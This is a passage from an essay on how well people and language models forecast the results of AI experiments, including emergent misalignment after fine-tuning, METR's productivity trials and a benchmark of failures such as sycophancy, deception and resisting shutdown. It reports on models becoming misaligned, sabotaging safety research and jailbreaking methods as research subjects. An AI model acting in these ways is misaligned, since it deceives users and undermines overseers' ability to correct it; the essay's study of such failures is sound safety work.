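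A reader objected below Ed Turner and colleagues' post that the new experiments involve a smaller jump, because the models learn to give bad advice in English and then give bad advice in English on other subjects. The reader also thought the jump from code to conversation had always been weak. On the questions registered in advance, the 5.7% for GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code was barely above the 5.2% for a version that researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests. Turner and colleagues replied that going from vitamins to advice on murdering a husband is already a large jump.

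The dispute affects how to interpret the survey, because respondents judged descriptions of results. "A model trained on insecure code praises Hitler" sounds astonishing whether the model does so in half its answers or one in twenty. If the researchers had asked for a rate, some respondents who dismissed the idea might have given a number close to 5.7%.

### Researchers judging ideas in their own field

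*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of separate results among these cases. Its comparison with human experts covered five topics in language research, including alignment, reasoning and agents. For each topic, five researchers judged between 6 and 12 pairs of ideas. The researchers had an average of 18.6 papers, and 68% had published on the topic they judged.

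For each pair, a researcher read a research goal, defined by a set of benchmarks, and detailed summaries of two methods with the results left out. One pair in the wider dataset compares two jailbreaking methods, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The researcher predicted which method would win on more of the benchmarks and wrote a reason. Each pair took nine minutes on average, and researchers received $50 per topic whether or not their predictions were correct. The experiments had already appeared in conference papers, so the study tested whether people could predict results they had not read, as with Lazarsfeld's soldiers.

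Researchers also said whether they had read about either idea, and Wen and colleagues dropped the three answers from people who had read about both. They kept answers from anyone who had read only the newer paper and might have remembered which method won. If so, that should have raised the scores.

The majority was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), with a standard error of about 7 points, so the predictors may still have some skill. If five people are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority will be right on 68% of pairs, which the data make unlikely. If each is right 55% of the time, the majority will be right on 59%, which the data do not rule out. Shared mistakes would lower the majority's accuracy in both cases.

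Two other figures are less encouraging than they look. Individual researchers agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with theirs 69% of the time, because each person's own vote helps make the majority. Wen and colleagues also took the most accurate researcher on each topic and present these five researchers' accuracy, 60.0% of pairs, as a ceiling on human performance. They picked these people using the same pairs, so luck raises the figure. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the most accurate would get 69% right on average. The 60% is therefore no evidence that some researchers had better judgment than others.

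The researchers in the study may have wrongly treated mathematical complexity as a sign that an idea would work, since they often chose the more complex idea in pairs where it worked worse. Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset, so the same researchers might do better on an ordinary sample. But the study suggests that publishing in a field does little to improve this kind of forecast, in line with what DellaVigna and Vivalt found for social science.

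### Programmers working with AI tools

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, collected forecasts for an experiment on people using models. For the experiment, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced programmers listed real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether the programmer could use AI tools.

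The programmers made forecasts too, estimating before each coin flip how long the task would take them with and without AI. On average, they expected AI to cut the time by 24%. METR also asked experts in economics and in machine learning, who expected cuts of 39% and 38%. In the experiment, tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI.

Even after doing the work themselves, the programmers estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time, when it had actually slowed them down. Nobody had told them the measured result, so this was not hindsight bias. Their mistake is a good reason to be wary when people say that a tool or a theory has helped them.

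The experts received detailed information about the study's design, the software projects and the programmers' experience with AI tools. METR told them that 25% of the programmers had used Cursor, the main tool in the study, but the correct figure was 44%, according to *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, a discussion on LessWrong. That error should have made the experts less optimistic, so it does not explain why their forecasts were too optimistic.

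METR asked the experts to predict a ratio, the time without AI divided by the time with AI. It offered to pay 50 × (1 − (true ratio − guess)²) dollars, or nothing if this was negative. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, so the true ratio was about 0.84. An expert who expected AI to cut the time by 39% would have entered 1.64 and earned about $18, while one who expected no effect would have entered 1 and earned $49. The ratio is also easy to get wrong, since someone who means "39% less time" but types 1.39 has forecast a cut of only 28%.

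Economists and machine learning researchers made forecasts only one percentage point apart despite their different expertise, perhaps because they drew on the same earlier studies. Becker and colleagues cite two experiments on artificial programming tasks, which found speedups of 56% and 21%, an average of 38.5%. A forecaster who used these results as a base rate would have made a similar prediction, though the match may be a coincidence. The base rate failed for large, mature projects that the programmers knew well, which the earlier tasks did not involve.

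How badly the experts did also depends on how certain the slowdown is. Its 95% interval runs from 2% to 39%. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, puts the probability of a slowdown at only 66% to 79% and finds the data compatible with large effects in either direction. If METR had asked for the probability that AI would slow the programmers down, the question would have resolved as yes, with perhaps a one in four chance that this answer was wrong.

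In February, METR (2026) described a follow-up that shows how quickly such a result can go out of date. From August 2025, 57 programmers, including ten from the original study, worked on more than 800 tasks with newer tools. AI now cut the ten returning programmers' time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 newcomers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

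METR considers these numbers unreliable because the people and tasks with the highest expected gains from AI were the most likely to be missing from the study. Some programmers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably contributed. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimate.

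The experts forecast 38% for the tools of early 2025, so they deserve no credit for that figure being at the edge of the interval for the ten returning programmers. METR's account of the follow-up doesn't mention any new forecasts.

### Benchmark scores and safety experiments

Forecasters have done better when they could extend a trend. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025, including the best scores on several benchmarks. One was RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems, on which the best score at the time was 0.60. The survey ran from November 30, 2024, to January 20, 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model in that period, so the organizers could compare forecasts made before and after the announcement.

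Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* later compared the forecasts with the results and found that the median forecast was mostly right on the five benchmarks related to AI research. In Epoch AI's simplified description, the typical respondent was a junior AI professional who worried about the technology's consequences. Respondents knew the current scores and the recent pace of improvement, but someone predicting what a model will do after an unusual kind of fine-tuning has no such information.

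Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that researchers often mispredicted the results of AI safety experiments, including experiments they were about to run themselves.

### What the cases have in common

Apart from the benchmark survey, these exercises were small. Five people judged each pair of ideas, Evans calls the emergent misalignment survey small, and the maze questionnaire relied on people who chose to comment on a forum post. There were even fewer separate results to forecast, since the maze team's 45 questions were all about one network and METR's experts predicted one trial. DellaVigna and Vivalt, by contrast, drew on 100 social science projects to reach general conclusions about who forecasts well.

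METR's experts expected too much, while the researchers surveyed about insecure code expected too little. The second error fits the earlier suspicion that forecasts about fine-tuning will tend to be too low. But these are only two cases, and researchers publicized both because the results were surprising.

Only the maze team started from a named theory, and it did not ask readers whether they held that theory. The researchers who judged pairs of ideas gave reasons, but they were choosing between methods, and the choice did not involve a psychological theory. The emergent misalignment survey was the best opportunity to compare people's theories with their predictions, since its list contained several real results that a theory should predict together. A final question about which account of model behavior respondents found most convincing could have shown whether people who thought in terms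 of personas were any less surprised.

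## Language models as forecasters of experiments on language models

Most of these exercises were small because specialists are few and their time is expensive. A language model can forecast every experiment a laboratory runs, and researchers can ask it again with new wording or an extra hint. Ning and colleagues used a model as their forecaster, which let them compare forecasts with and without explanations for 336 experiments.

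Comparing specialists' forecasts with those of language models also helps to show whether specialists know more than the published research contains. A large language model is trained on much of that research, so its forecast is a rough estimate of what the research implies about a new experiment. Suppose specialists predict that the flattery-trained model will endorse 12% of the false claims, several language models predict 6%, and the result is 20%. If specialists are closer in experiment after experiment, they probably know something that the literature does not spell out, perhaps from fine-tuning models themselves. If the language models are usually as accurate, the specialists may only be repeating what they have read.

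People and models can agree and both be wrong. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports that 15 experts predicted the winners of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a web page on real users. The experts were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of 50 tests. They agreed so strongly that they amounted to about 1.8 independent forecasters. Sixteen votes from language models amounted to about two, and the models shared the experts' mistaken ideas about which pages should win. Asking a model 16 times shows how much its answers vary, but it does not provide 16 independent forecasts.

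### Forecasting misalignment from the training data

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues released AlignmentForecastBench, a set of over 5,000 forecasting questions built from multiple-choice tests. They fine-tuned 17 models on datasets of 1,000 examples each, drawn from a set of 32. Ten of the datasets each show one kind of bad behavior in one subject, such as business advice that praises flawed plans. Six contain correct answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 consist of ordinary training data in which 0% to 50% of the examples are bad. The questions cover 16 kinds of failure, including sycophancy, deception and resisting shutdown.

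As described earlier, a failure counts as having "emerged" only if the rise in bad answers is statistically significant and larger than the drift after harmless training. Each model answers 200 questions 20 times each, before and after fine-tuning, and with that many answers a rise of half a percentage point can be significant. The second test therefore sets a floor for each model and behavior:

floor = average change after harmless training + K × standard deviation of those changes

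The harmless training consists of separate runs on the six datasets of correct answers. Chen and colleagues chose K for each model so that no more than about 5% of these runs would pass. For example, if harmless training raised a model's rate by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and K was 3, a rise would have to exceed a floor of 2.5 points. The floor is close to zero on very stable models, and about 15% of the failures that emerged after other training were rises of less than 1 point. Removing these rises hardly changed the forecasters' scores.

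The forecasters had to predict the behavior of the five most capable models on nine datasets. Methods that learned from earlier results could use only those from the 12 weaker models and from other datasets. A developer about to train its next model faces the same problem.

The main score is the AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case in which the failure emerged than to a random case in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The test had 95 cases in which a failure emerged and 331 in which it did not, or 31,445 pairs. A forecaster with an AUROC of 0.80 ranks about 25,200 of them correctly. The AUROC does not measure calibration, since halving every probability leaves the order unchanged, so it is best read together with the Brier score.

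Chen and colleagues asked 17 leading language models for a probability directly. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. On a version of the test in which half the failures emerged, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Anthropic's Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time. The prompts described the floor but did not give its value, which may account for some of the errors. A developer would not know the value either without six extra training runs.

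The best method used a logistic regression to combine four signals into a probability. The first two were the base rate of the behavior in earlier training runs and the model's own rate before fine-tuning. For the third, one language model sampled 100 to 200 examples from the dataset and wrote a short report on any bad patterns, and a second model then rated from 0 to 100 how coherently the data pushed toward the behavior. The fourth was the highest of these ratings across all the behaviors, which measures how broadly the dataset corrupts the model. A case with average values on all four signals gets about 12%, and one whose two data ratings are both a standard deviation above average gets about 48%.

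This method reached an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.134. Chen and colleagues also refitted the formula with fewer signals to show which signals the accuracy depends on.

| Forecast based on | AUROC, all cases | AUROC within one behavior | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behavior's base rate | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.153 |
| Base rate and the model's starting rate | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.148 |
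| Both of these and the breadth rating | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.133 |

The base rate alone beat all 17 language models, but within one behavior it is no better than chance because it can't distinguish between datasets. Reading the data makes it possible to distinguish them, but doesn't help rank cases that share a dataset, which the formula did equally well with and without the data ratings. The flattery team could use a system that reads the data to compare the datasets for versions A and B, but would learn little about whether some other model would react differently.

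The breadth rating draws on the idea that a corrupt dataset teaches a model a bad character, and its correlation with the number of failures that emerged was 0.79. A supporter of the persona selection model could fairly find this encouraging, but the result can't yet be credited to the theory, because nobody compared the breadth ratings with those of a reader asked only how bad the data looked.

Chen and colleagues did not test any people, so nobody knows whether specialists would have done better than 0.80 or would also have done worse than the base rate. With only nine datasets in the test set, a specialist could read a sample from each and answer in an afternoon.

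### Predicting the results of machine learning experiments

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the size of an effect as well as its direction. Language models first proposed and carried out 288 changes to working solutions for eight past competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine learning contests. The researchers asked for half of the changes to improve the solution and for the other half to be plausible but make it worse. Five models then read the code and each proposed change, and predicted the new score. The researchers could use 269 of the changes.

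Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an R² of 0.49, so its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the results. Fable 5.1 reached 0.41 and GPT-6 Astra 0.38, while the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 reached 0.18 and 0.13. The five models correctly predicted the direction of 69% to 82% of the changes. Judging from how often the changes helped, always predicting a worse score would have been right at most about 57% of the time.

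Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a change moved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. But any forecaster who cannot tell in advance which changes will be large will show this pattern, and a perfectly calibrated one with an R² of 0.49 would have predicted only about 1. For a team with a forecast, it is more useful to know how large the result will be, given the prediction. The published figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8, and for the other four models it averaged 0.6 to 0.7. A team should therefore shrink these models' forecasts, as DellaVigna and Vivalt do with economists' forecasts.

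The researchers ran each change only once, so they do not know how much of the remaining error is noise. *TasteVal* (2026), which asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, measured this noise by repeating 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds. It found that even a perfect forecaster would miss by about a fifth of the typical step from one score to the next. A team that collects machine forecasts can estimate this limit for its own experiments by rerunning a few of them.

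Training on past results seems to help. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) fine-tuned a small model to pick the better of two research ideas, the task on which panels of five researchers had done no better than chance. The model's accuracy rose from 20% to 77%. Random guessing would get 50%, so the 20% suggests that the model had some consistent fault before fine-tuning, and it is fairer to compare the 77% with 50%.

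Forecasts can also save computation once an experiment is under way. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol read the early results of sets of pretraining runs and chose one run per set to continue. The chosen runs ended close to the best final loss in their sets, and this method used at least a third less computation than continuing the current leaders. Like Marin's forecasts, these concern loss, not behavior.

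*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human experts on 405 questions about experimental results from recent papers in physics, chemistry and biology. Models got 14% to 26% right, and the experts about 20%. The experts were much better at knowing when they could answer. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they thought nobody could answer without running the experiment to about 80% on those they thought most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the result. Specialists on model behavior may have the same advantage, and researchers can check this by asking them in a survey how predictable each result is.

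### Completing safety papers

A 2026 post on an AI safety forum tested whether language models can guess which experiments researchers ran. The poster used a language model to cut four recent AI alignment papers down to their main findings, then had seven models propose up to 64 follow-up experiments for each paper. A judge model checked whether any proposal matched an experiment in the removed text.

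How many hidden experiments the models found depended more on the paper than on the model. Between them, the models found all eight in one paper but only two of the seven in another. Five of those seven concerned inoculation prompting, which means telling a model to behave badly during training so that it doesn't learn to do so in general. No model proposed this on its own. When the poster revealed one of the five results, the models proposed the most closely related experiment in about a quarter of their attempts, but they never found two of the others.

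This test can show how far a published experiment's design follows from its main finding, which helps a team judge whether a specialist's idea for an experiment was original. It does not measure forecasting in the sense used here, because a proposal counted as a match even if it predicted the opposite result. The test also counted sensible experiments as misses if the researchers had not run them.

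A critic in the comments pointed out that the post covered few papers, with few attempts at each. The poster had made four attempts for each combination of model, paper and number of proposals, and the margins of error were often larger than the differences between models. The critic also raised a more serious problem with training cutoffs, the dates when models' training data ends. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, but the post listed it as having memorized a paper that came out in December. The poster had asked each model whether it recognized the paper, and a model can answer yes without having seen it.

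The poster then asked the models to name each paper's authors from its title. None could name any author of the December paper. Several named four of the five authors of another paper, but these were researchers who had discovered emergent misalignment, so a model could have guessed them from the topic. The critic suggested asking a model for everything it remembers about a paper and comparing the answer with that of a model released before the paper existed. The older model's answer shows how much a model can get right by guessing, without any memory of the paper.

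### Models predicting themselves

Chen and colleagues found that models forecast the effects of their own fine-tuning worse than other forecasters did, with an AUROC of 0.448. The models forecasting themselves were also weaker overall, so they may be bad at forecasting in general.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, separated the two explanations by changing whom the question was about. They measured models' behavior in nine evaluations, one of which recorded how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, for each of many school and university subjects. They then checked whether various forecasts identified the situations in which a model misbehaves most.

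| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| The measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

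When a model predicts its own behavior, it mostly describes how AI assistants behave in general. Models also estimated lower rates of harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points on average. Larger models from leading companies were no more accurate about themselves. The flattery team would do better to run its 500 messages on a few other models and use their rates as a baseline before asking any model for a prediction.

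Another group tried to train a model to predict how it would generalize after fine-tuning. They wrote 100 small datasets of bad advice, each on a different subject such as careers or finance, and fine-tuned copies of the model on them. They then put examples from one dataset into the original model's prompt, asked it a question on another subject, and trained it to answer as the fine-tuned copy had. This worked for a model with 4 billion parameters, which also made better predictions for datasets left out of this training, but failed for a model with 0.5 billion.

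The researchers acknowledge that these predictions were not hard. Anyone who knows about emergent misalignment would expect a model trained on bad career advice to give bad financial advice too. In an odder case, they trained a model to call now-Polish cities by their former German names, such as Danzig. When questioned afterward, the model named Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and Germany as the one that is too aggressive. The forecasting model had predicted Belgium and Montenegro. The researchers wanted to test more cases like this but could not reproduce enough surprising generalization in models small enough for them to train.

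### Forecasts as a control for claims about inner states

Researchers can also use machine forecasts to decide whether a result is evidence for a psychological claim. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4 filled in a clinical anxiety questionnaire. Its score was low at first, rose to the high-anxiety range after it read a story about a traumatic event, and fell partway back after it read a relaxation exercise. The researchers interpreted the fall as an effect of the exercise. But GPT-4's training data includes many descriptions of how people feel after traumatic events, so it could have produced the same scores by continuing the story plausibly.

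*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (November 2026) proposes asking other language models to predict the result. These models read the story and a description of the questionnaire, then forecast the score twice, once for a person who read the story and once for a model that did. They must come from companies other than the one that made the model under study, because a copy of that model would share all its tendencies and its forecast could match for that reason alone. Before running the experiment, the team states how close a forecast must come to count as a match.

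If the forecasts match, the result is about equally probable whether the model has an inner state or is only continuing the text. In terms of the earlier calculation about emergent misalignment, the result should therefore not change anyone's mind about whether the state exists. If the forecasts miss and the effect persists across repeated runs, researchers have a reason to look inside the model for its cause, but they still have no proof of an inner state.

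The proposal tests this on the anxiety experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B all predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall in the score. They failed to predict two results. In the original study, the score had also fallen after GPT-4 read a vacuum cleaner manual, meant as a neutral text, but this fall did not reappear in new runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's own score repeatedly fell more after the relaxation texts than any forecast had predicted. In a related study of induced emotions, a mindfulness text cut the ratings of models that had not been made sad or anxious by more than half.

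A forecaster cannot read a change in a model's weights the way it can read a story, so for fine-tuned models the proposal replaces the forecast with a "told copy", the model before fine-tuning with the training examples in its prompt. The flattery team would show this model a large sample of the flattering replies and then send it the 500 messages. If it also endorsed about 20% of the false claims, reading the examples would be enough to produce the effect. If it stayed at 4%, the training had an effect that reading the examples did not, provided the model can use such examples on some other task.

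One project to train a model to predict its own generalization started from the observation that emergent misalignment appears after fine-tuning but not when a model only reads the examples. A copy of the model that is only told about the training would therefore probably not show the effect. This difference would not show that the trained model has a hostile inner state, because the training might have strengthened a villain the model already knew from fiction. Distinguishing these explanations would take a further experiment, such as suppressing the internal feature that corresponds to the villain.

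None of 43 published studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce similar states in them used a forecast or a told copy. Two language models classified the studies and agreed on 41, but no person has checked the classifications. The control takes only a few hundred model queries, so researchers have little excuse for leaving it out.

The control's main weakness is that it can discard real evidence. If models do have states that resemble human ones, many effects of those states will be what a reader of human writing would expect. The authors accept this weakness and have not measured how often the control discards a true match. As language models become better forecasters, it will probably discard more results, even if the models under study stay the same.

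### When the forecaster has read the result

A language model may have been trained on the paper that reports the results it is asked to forecast, which would make its forecast worthless. This contamination also distorts the control just described, because a forecasting model that has memorized the anxiety study would reproduce its results from memory, and researchers would wrongly discount those results. All the forecasting models in that test answered that they did not know the study, but the forum test showed that such answers are unreliable.

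It can be impossible to tell afterward how a model reached a correct forecast. One task in Bansal and colleagues' study, from a competition that ended years ago, was to predict which requests for a free pizza on an internet forum had succeeded. A proposed change added a column recording whether the giver's name was known. The score improved by 2.75 standard deviations, and Opus 5.5 had predicted 2.96. The model may have inferred that requests with a known giver usually succeeded, or it may have encountered the column in a discussion of the competition.

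Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date does not solve the problem, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models cannot reliably judge when they learned something. Fischhoff's students could not set aside the ending of a story either. Date-filtered web searches also let later information through. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes one that returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College, which was relevant to the question only because of the events of January 6, 2021.

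A researcher who has to use published results can split the model's reasoning into claims and check when each became public, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* does. The accuracy lost by allowing only the earlier claims shows how much of the original score came from later information. Using only recent papers, as Sehwag and colleagues did with work published after March 2025, works only until developers train models on newer text. AlignmentForecastBench has the same limit, because its data are now public.

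The best protection is to ask about results that do not exist yet, which a team that fine-tunes models can do before every run. The flattery team can add machine forecasts to its record as follows:

1. Before training starts, give at least two models from different companies the same description and questions as the human forecasters. Neither company should be the one that made the model being trained.
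2. Turn off web search, and include an older model that predates the closest published experiment.
3. Ask each question in several wordings and several times. Average the answers for each model and report their spread.
4. Afterward, ask each model what it knows about similar experiments, and record its training cutoff.
5. Save the prompts, settings, model versions and every answer with the preregistered plan.
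6. Keep the machine forecasts from the human forecasters until they have answered, and ask them whether they consulted a chatbot.

If a specialist pastes the survey into a chatbot and submits its answer, that answer adds nothing to the machine forecasts, and the team would count it as human agreement unless they knew where it came from.
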